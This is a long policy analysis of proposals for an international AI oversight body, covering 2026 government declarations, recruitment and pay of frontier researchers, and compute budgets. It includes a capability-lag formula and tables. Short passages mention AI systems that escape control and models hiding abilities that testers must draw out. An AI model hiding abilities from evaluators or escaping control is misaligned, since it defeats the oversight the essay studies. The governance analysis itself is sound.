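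An essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook proposed copying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes common technical standards for air travel and leaves national regulators to enforce them. Pilots and airlines report near misses without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, and the essay suggested that AI companies might be more open under a similar rule. Trager, Harack and colleagues had already proposed a stronger version in 2023. Their international AI organization would certify countries according to how well they regulate AI, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed. Either kind of organization would need people who can judge a regulator's work. The regulators would need to understand the models, so the problem of keeping up with the companies would shift to the national level.

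| Type of body | Example | Its own research | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole developer | Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Builds the most advanced models | Narrow models and those below the compute cap |
| Joint laboratory | CERN for AI plans; Intelsat model (2025) | Builds or studies advanced models | Build rival models in most versions |
| Inspecting agency | OpenAI founders' essay (2023) | Tests models; no laboratory described | Build frontier models, subject to audits |
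| Safety laboratory | AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues (2023) | Studies companies' models and how to make them safe | Build frontier models |
| Enforcer of a halt | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty (2025) | Methods of verification | Train models below 10²⁴ calculations, some of them monitored |
| Standards or evidence body | UN scientific panel; planned Standards Authority | Reviews others' work; the Authority may also test | Build frontier models |

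### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatures came from the leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the President of the European Commission. More than 30 countries later backed it, according to the Regroup Playbook essay. The United States and China were not on the list, and Britain and France were not on it at launch.

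The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but they don't include research among its tasks. The declaration leaves open whether the institution's own staff would decide when a model had crossed a threshold or take the word of a company or a national institute.

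Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN system, but wanted to keep the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. enikos.gr's *AI*, which relayed the interview, took this as an allusion to President Trump.

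A former OECD chief of staff argued in IPS Journal that the declaration should also have called for mandatory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. She cited as a precedent the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose technical body assesses each country. Members approve the assessments by consensus minus one, so a country cannot block its own. The rule would suit an AI body whose most important members are also home to the companies it assesses.

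Two months later the UN was still arguing over much smaller steps. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That week a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft supports the scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI governance, and it excludes military uses. CNews wrote that Western governments objected most to its language on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. The full Assembly was due to vote in December. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation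 Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to Mills.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

Many critics think nobody could verify compliance with such an agency's controls. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that checking compliance with a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible, because AI has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other products. The Regroup Playbook essay argued similarly that the IAEA polices scarce materials and industrial plants, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them. This is a strong argument against an agency that has to find hidden models, but it matters less for one that tests models its members admit to having. Training a frontier model also still takes a data centre that is hard to hide. However, a government or company that wanted to evade the agency would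 choose methods that the agency could not detect.

The American government objects to the whole idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan equated centralized control with tyranny. A year later Trump again rejected any international scheme, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the three companies had approached at least two people about running their Standards Authority, including Krishnan, who had by then left the White House. Taking the job would suggest that he objects to a government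 body but not to common standards.

Kratsios told the Council in September 2026 that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The 1946 consultants would have agreed, but they drew the opposite conclusion and proposed giving the agency laboratories so that it would understand what it governed. Kratsios is right about an institution that has only lawyers and diplomats. But an agency could not easily gain that understanding without American support, because most of the leading companies are American and it could not compel them to show their models to its scientists.

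Meta and Nvidia argue that the planned Standards Authority would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Rich companies can pass costly tests more easily, and the companies writing the standards are likely to choose ones that suit them. This objection applies most strongly to a body that the companies run. An intergovernmental agency with its own researchers would have less need to rely on the industry's judgment of what is dangerous, so the objection is partly an argument for a research mandate.

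Quartz doubted that the IAEA is a good model, pointing out that North Korea expelled its inspectors and that it has struggled with tight budgets. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, said in October that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with AI systems that escape control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. National rules could take effect sooner than a treaty, and a large market can influence companies abroad, but such rules give a government little control over a model that a company trains in another country and uses only internally.

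## Whether an international AI body could recruit frontier researchers

Most of these proposals depend on hiring people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies the new body would oversee. The 1946 consultants counted on research to attract good scientists, but AI companies also offer research, usually with more compute and for far more money than any government pays. Britain has been hiring frontier researchers at government salaries since 2023, which provides some evidence on whether enough of them would come anyway.

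### What an international organization can pay

Organizations in the UN system mostly share one pay scale, based on the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The law journal article *Noblemaire Principle in the Context of International Civil Service* (2016) recounts that a League committee under Georges Noblemaire tied salaries to those of the best-paying member's civil service so that the League could recruit from the civil service of every member. The British civil service paid best at the time, but the UN has always used the American one as its benchmark.

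Officials compare the net pay of UN staff in New York with that of US federal employees in Washington who have similar responsibilities, and allow for the difference in living costs. The General Assembly wants UN pay to be 10 to 20 per cent higher, ideally 15. If the gap falls to 13 per cent or rises to 17, the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) adjusts salaries, according to FICSA's *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage*, an article from a federation of UN staff associations.

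The UN salary scale has five professional grades, P-1 to P-5, with directors ranked above them. UN organizations apply the scale worldwide and add a "post adjustment" for local prices, according to the International Civil Service Commission. Senior specialists are usually graded P-5 and take home very roughly $160,000 to $210,000 a year in New York or Geneva. Most staff pay no national income tax on their salaries.

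The Noblemaire principle keeps UN pay competitive with governments but does little to help the UN compete with companies. The US government has the same problem, since its general pay scale stops a little below $200,000 before tax. The ICSC says one purpose of the common system is to avoid competition for staff between UN bodies, and a special rate for AI researchers would defeat that purpose. FICSA reports that the General Assembly has asked for options that would narrow the UN's lead over US civil service pay, so governments are pushing against higher salaries.

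The founders of an international AI body could keep it out of the UN common system of salaries. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own pay scales, which are higher than the UN's, but even there a senior specialist earns at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

### What the companies pay

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The New York Times then reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had turned down an earlier offer of half as much.

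Very few people received offers like these. The Wall Street Journal's December 2025 estimate is a better guide to ordinary pay. It put OpenAI's stock awards that year at an average of about $1.5 million per employee across the whole staff, so researchers probably received more. The stock may also rise or fall sharply in value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express.

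| Employer | Post | Approximate yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| UN system | P-5 specialist in New York or Geneva | $160,000 to $210,000 after tax |
| US government | Top of the general scale | Just under $200,000 before tax |
| UK AI Security Institute | Senior technical staff | Up to £145,000 ($195,000) before tax |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Average employee | $1.5 million in stock, plus salary |
| Meta, 2025 | One highly sought researcher | Over $60 million, on average, for four years |

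Governments could afford to match the ordinary rate, since a hundred researchers at $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year, somewhat less than the IAEA spends on verification. But finance ministers would have to defend paying international officials several times as much as their own heads of government, and the body's inspectors and lawyers would question earning a tenth as much as the researchers.

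### How the British institute hires

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public body can recruit frontier researchers without matching company pay. According to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its job advertisements mention colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, an American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

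Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000. Its job listing *Sub Team Lead* offered between £105,000 and £145,000 for a post that involved leading researchers and dealing directly with AI companies. Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them call a "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express. A British employee on £145,000 takes home about £89,000, or $119,000, before pension contributions. A UN official at grade P-5 in Geneva takes home more, so an international AI body on the ordinary UN scale could pay better than the public employer that has done best at hiring frontier researchers.

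The AI Security Institute relied less on pay than on other attractions to recruit staff. Its *Careers* page promises access to several frontier models before release, ample compute, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Technical staff also receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary, which lifts their pay above normal civil service rates. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, though non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules.

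Irving's *Reflections on AISI* describes the appeal of working there. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research for policy advice, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's scale and model access. He now calls this a "bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or research that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks companies explore a fairly narrow range of safety strategies, partly from groupthink, which leaves a lot of good research for others. He also valued being close to senior officials who wanted to understand AI and could act on what he told them.

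An international body would find it hard to offer researchers the direct influence on policy that a national one can. A researcher in London can brief a minister who may change policy that month. Her counterpart in Geneva would probably report to a board of governments, some of which would dispute her findings for political reasons. London also has a large pool of AI researchers who can change jobs without moving house, largely because DeepMind is there, whereas a body in Vienna or Geneva would have to ask nearly everyone it hired to move. Family ties can also draw researchers away, as with Irving, who is leaving for family reasons to return to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit research organization.

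The institute has also found it hard to keep its leaders. By late November 2026 it listed both Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff. Leung became its vice-chair in September, and Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been running it as interim director. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, the Financial Times reported that month that several staff were on sick leave with stress, which the newspaper's sources attributed to tight testing schedules and fear of how fast AI was advancing. According to Kommersant's summary, a former employee told the newspaper that believing you are working on the most important problem in the world can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. People who accept low pay for a cause may also overwork.

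However, the institute does not seem short of applicants. It was advertising no technical posts in late November, although the government had promised it an additional £120 million a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### The American and European offices

The equivalent US body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If it spent everything on salaries at the top of the federal scale, it could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for compute. The United States has the most AI researchers of any country, so the body's size mainly reflects what the government chose to spend.

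The European Commission's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists, administrators and technical specialists. In 2024 it advertised its first technology posts on ordinary EU contracts, with pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states, which rules out most Americans, Chinese and Indians and, since Brexit, most British people. The Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, so a specialist who wants to change what companies do might still prefer to work there.

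### Why CERN attracts physicists

CERN is the usual example of an international body that attracts first-rate scientists without paying bank salaries, but it employs few of them itself. Most of its roughly 2,600 staff are engineers, technicians and administrators, and only a few per cent are research physicists. More than 10,000 scientists from other institutions use its machines, and those institutions pay their salaries.

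Physicists go to CERN mainly because they can't do the work elsewhere. Its Large Hadron Collider collides protons at higher energies than any other accelerator, so a physicist who wanted to study the Higgs boson after its discovery in 2012 had little choice. An international AI body would lack this advantage, because AI companies have the best equipment and could probably buy more whenever the body caught up.

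Open publication matters nearly as much. Physicists build careers on what they publish, and CERN's results are open, so a young physicist can spend five years there and return to a university with a better record. A researcher who spent that time testing secret models and finding weaknesses that should not be published might have very little to show the next employer. The British institute deals with this by publishing part of its work and sharing the rest only with agencies and companies.

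CERN also has no commercial rival, because discoveries like the Higgs boson don't make money. It does compete with industry for programmers and electronics engineers, and its experience recruiting them is probably closest to what an AI body would face.

An AI body could copy CERN's arrangement for visiting researchers. University researchers could keep their posts and salaries, and spend a few months a year working with the models the body can access. They would have to accept secrecy, but the body could get help from far more people than it could hire.

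### Why a researcher might leave a company

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed. Coxon told the BBC that former colleagues were also frightened (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned in February (BISI, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*). The Financial Times counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind over safety in two years.

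Twelve people are few compared with the companies' thousands of employees, but a dozen senior people would make a good start for a new laboratory. Where they go next is less encouraging. Sharma said he would study poetry, and Hieu Pham left OpenAI, citing the toll on his mental health, and went home to Vietnam. Some people who leave over safety are exhausted and may not want another job that involves constantly thinking about catastrophe.

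The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in 2026, is evidence of much wider concern. Its title suggests that it is about the speed of AI development. If one signer in twenty would take a large pay cut to work for an overseer, that would be about 55 people, or half the technical staff of the British institute. That proportion is a guess, and signing a letter is much easier than giving up a million dollars a year. Several company chiefs were also calling for a slower pace that September, so many signers may have felt they were agreeing with their employers.

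Researchers who think their company is about to build something dangerous may stay because they believe they can best prevent it from inside. To recruit them, an international body would have to persuade them that its findings could stop or change a release, and that would depend on the powers governments gave it. A body that could only publish advice would probably fail to persuade them, even if it paid well.

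### Passports and security clearances

The UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to put competence first in hiring and then to recruit from as many countries as possible. The UN Secretariat calculates a desirable range of posts for each country, and governments complain when they fall below theirs. Such ranges might do less harm in AI than they seem to, because a body that needed French, Indian or Chinese staff could recruit them from among researchers working in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with the strongest papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. More than half of the top 2 per cent worked in the United States, but only a little over a quarter had taken their first degree there, and about as many had taken theirs in China.

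The body would then have to get security clearance for its recruits. In Britain, the ordinary levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. An international body has no security service to vet people. NATO has the same problem and relies on each member to vet its own citizens, which works because the members are allies. In a body that included both the United States and China, each would be vouching for people the other suspected.

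The suspicion that international staff might spy has some basis. In 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN's staff in New York, as he paid for secret documents about American military equipment. Companies that fear theft would probably refuse to hand over their models unless they trusted everyone with access to them.

Governments can also restrict who may use a model. A speaker in the House of Lords said in June 2026 that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make two of its models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. If a similar order applied to an international body, most of its staff could lose access within hours to the models they were testing.

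### Shares, and jobs to go back to

Researchers from the companies usually own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a choice he called "expensive". An employee who sold in 2023 would have missed most of a more than two hundredfold rise in the company's value, although part of that rise was money from new investors. An international body would have to require such sales or bar researchers from working on their former employers' models, and barring them would waste the knowledge it hired them for.

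Conflicts of interest would also arise when researchers left the body for industry. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to a global lobbying role, because he intended to keep chairing a public research agency. If the body used short contracts, as the IAEA and the OPCW normally do, its staff would be looking for their next job from the start, and the companies they inspected would be the obvious employers.

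It is less clear that the prospect of a later company job makes staff lenient. A 2015 study by DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending the agency's targets had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because this showed how good they were. It found some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington. A long ban on joining a company after leaving would protect the body's reputation, but it would put off the young researchers it most needs, since a two-year gap is a long time in AI.

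### Borrowing experts from governments

An international AI body could ask governments to lend it staff, as the IAEA does with weapons specialists. In the 1990s, rich countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Poorer countries, which could not afford to do the same, complained that the lenders were getting posts and influence outside the normal rules, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the officers out.

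Few governments have AI experts to spare. If Britain lent 20 people, it would lose up to a fifth of its technical staff, and Australia opened its AI security centre only this year. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset may also prefer that its best testers work on its own systems. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Sharing expertise this way is easier for Britain than lending staff, because they stay in London.

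### How many people it would need

There seems to be no careful published estimate of how many staff an international AI body would need for each task, but existing organizations give a rough idea. The British institute tests most leading models and does some safety research with about 100 technical staff, though it depends on companies for access. An international body that tested the same models could plausibly manage with a similar number, and the British institute's experience suggests that it could recruit them.

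Building a frontier model takes more people, with rarer skills. OpenAI credited several hundred contributors on GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 authors on the report of a leading model in late 2024. Among them are the few dozen people who have run very large training runs and know why they fail, and companies make their most extreme offers to these people. A joint laboratory would have to hire away a good number of them, probably from several companies at once, unless governments closed the companies' own projects and left them with nowhere else to work.

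Checking data centres would need more staff but fewer exceptional people. Inspectors would have to understand chips, networks and electricity supply, which plenty of engineers do, and the body could train a replacement for one who left in months. All these staff together would still be a tiny number compared with the tenth of the world's physicists and chemists that Oppenheimer imagined working for the Authority.

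## Whether an international AI body could afford frontier computing

If an international AI body built frontier models, the computing would cost far more than its researchers' salaries, even if it paid them what AI companies do. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have inherited the American atomic plants, but an AI body would have to rent or buy its equipment in competition with the richest companies in the world.

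### What the companies spend

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times its estimate for GPT-4. Companies seldom publish these figures, so some later models may have used more.

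The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The final run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data and unreleased models.

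Analysts compare companies' computing power by converting their chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

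The largest data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

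Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of this has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Bank of America thinks the largest companies' investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors may resist spending this much. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a single day in late October.

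### What governments spend

| Spender | Approximate sum for a year |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital investment | $720–740 billion |
| OpenAI, compute | $50 billion |
| CERN, whole budget | $1.5 billion |
| IAEA, regular budget | $0.5 billion |
| UK AI Security Institute, whole budget | $80 million |

The IAEA's regular budget would pay for three or four days of OpenAI's compute, and CERN's budget would pay for about eleven days. Governments sometimes pay for larger scientific projects. CERN's proposed next collider would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, but its members would spread that over more than a decade.

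Europe's largest attempt to buy AI computing with public money is the European Union's plan for up to seven "gigafactories", the data centres that von der Leyen announced in 2025. Germany's research ministry describes them as sites with more than 100,000 AI processors each, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). JUPITER, the largest European supercomputer, has about 24,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tender is worth over €30 billion, but that the EU had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened in July. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the 27 member states pledged a total of about €3 billion. It also reports that public funds may cover at most 35 per cent, so most of the money has to come from private investors.

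Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that the organizers plan to choose the winners early in 2027 and that the first phase should start within 18 months. At the present rate of growth, the record for the largest site would by then be about seven times today's. The timetable may also slip. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from would-be bidders that few companies want to rent computing to train their own models, and that most of the promised EU money depends on a budget nobody has agreed.

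Britain's best-known public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. In January 2025 the government promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. That is ambitious for a public budget, but it means growth of about 1.8 times a year, while the computing used in frontier training runs grows five times a year.

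An international body would also need permission to buy the chips. The EU's gigafactories would run on American chips, and the US government controls their export. Huawei cannot buy the best American chips and makes its own. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How far behind a smaller budget would leave it

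A model's ability depends on its effective compute, meaning the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose the leading company's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, and the international body always has a share s of it. The body today is then where the leader was L years ago, when the leader had g^L times less. So s = 1/g^L, and taking logarithms gives the capability lag in years:

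L = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve customers. If that still holds, $25 billion of the $50 billion it spends on compute this year will go to research and training. A plausible share for an international body is then 1/25, if it spends $1 billion a year on compute. That is already generous, since $1 billion is about twice the IAEA's regular budget.

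A value of 15 for g combines fivefold growth in hardware with a threefold gain from better algorithms. The threefold gain is rounded from a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers. The lag is then ln(25)/ln(15) = 3.22/2.71, or about 1.2 years.

That result depends on the body keeping its share, which would mean expanding its hardware fivefold every year. If OpenAI's spending tripled again each year, the body would need $3 billion in 2027 and $9 billion in 2028. Governments have never funded an international organization like that. With a flat budget, the body would have only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and would need ln(25)/ln(3), or about 2.9 years, to reach the leader's current level. If cheaper chips let a dollar buy a third more computing each year, the wait would fall to about 2.3 years. But the leader would keep advancing, and with a flat budget and only better algorithms,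 the body's lag would start at 1.2 years and grow by about seven months every year.

All these inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a good deal. The table gives the lag in years for a body that keeps a constant share.

| Share of the leader's compute | g = 6 (hardware 2x, algorithms 3x) | g = 15 (5x and 3x) | g = 30 (6x and 5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
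| 1/10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1/25 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1/100 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Faster progress shortens the lag, but this doesn't help the overseer. The body has the same small share of compute in every column, and when progress is faster, more happens in each month it is behind. It could miss more new dangers with a nine-month lag in a fast year than with a two-year lag in a slow one.

### Open-weight models do better than the formula

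Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, offer a rough test of how close a developer with less compute can stay to the frontier, because the companies that make the best of them have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI compared the best open model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with the past record of the best closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average the open models were four months behind, or six if catching up required scoring strictly higher than the closed model. The average gap in score was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

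The formula would have predicted much longer lags. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/11 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. With g = 15, those shares imply lags of about 11 and 20 months, but Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. The estimates for both American models are speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

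The formula counts only compute and assumes that everyone has the same methods, but the leaders have already shown followers what works. After OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip the ones that failed, and experiments take up most of the leaders' research budget. Denain and Wu looked for this saving in the accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax used 23 per cent of its research compute on final runs, against about 10 per cent at OpenAI, which is consistent with such a saving. Z.ai used 12 per cent, only slightly more than OpenAI, so its accounts give little evidence of one.

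Followers also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concluded that distillation probably lets a developer match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The figures above are roughly consistent with this. A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, so if GPT-5 is the right comparison, Moonshot got about 4.6 times more out of its hardware than the formula implies.

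Public tests probably overstate how far the followers have caught up. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. In hacking, open models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leaders also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the real gap is wider than outsiders can measure. Still, open models are good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

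Freely available open models undermine the case for training a model merely to stay informed. With $1 billion a year and no help from copying, the body would be 14 months behind the frontier, whereas it could download a free model that is four to seven months behind. Its researchers could study that model's internals and retrain it, which companies rarely let outsiders do with closed models. But companies could stop releasing open models. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, and Meta has wavered on open release.

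### Training a rival model and testing one

Testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training one does. Denain and Wu convert training compute into chip-hours by dividing it by the chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice:

chip-hours = FLOP / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × utilization × 3,600)

If ordinary training runs at 15 to 35 per cent utilization and each chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 400 million to 940 million chip-hours and cost about $600 million to $2.8 billion to rent. This excludes the experiments that precede the run.

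Suppose the body tests a finished model by setting it 10,000 difficult tasks, each of which occupies ten chips for an hour. This hypothetical but fairly demanding programme would take 100,000 chip-hours and cost at most $300,000, which is several thousand times less. Particular dangers can be even cheaper to measure. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

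Testing costs more as models take on longer tasks, and a tester who suspects a hidden ability may have to retrain the model to bring it out. Even so, the British institute tests models on a budget that CERN would spend in about three weeks. An agency could probably afford many times the compute it needs for testing, but it would also need access to the models.

Testers cannot easily study how a dangerous ability develops during training, or whether a safety method that works on a small model still works on a very large one. Studying those questions requires training runs, some of them large, and Irving thought this was among the research that went most smoothly inside companies. A body with $1 billion a year could run many experiments well below the frontier, but it would have to guess whether the results held at the frontier.

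### Models that companies keep for their own research

The companies increasingly use their most advanced models to build the next ones. Epoch AI wrote in April that the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the percentages were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May.

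OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Both companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, but they know best what happens in their own laboratories.

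An overseer with access only to released models would therefore lack one of the main tools of the people it oversees. Suppose internal models doubled the leader's yearly gain from algorithms, from threefold to sixfold, while the body's stayed at threefold. By the formula, the body's lag would then grow by about ten weeks every year, even if it kept its share of the hardware. Released models would make up part of the difference, since they are usually only months behind the internal ones. But a company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a body lent the same model would have enough chips for far fewer.

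### Levies, compute shares and pooled machines

Governments could finance the body with a levy on the industry. A levy of one per cent on the four largest companies' planned investment would raise about $7 billion a year, some 15 times the IAEA's regular budget. The revenue would grow with the companies' spending, so the body could keep pace without asking finance ministers for more every year. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds set a precedent by collecting contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. But most of the money would come from American companies, and their government opposes an international AI body. The body's income would also depend on the industry's growth, which might make it slower to recommend a halt.

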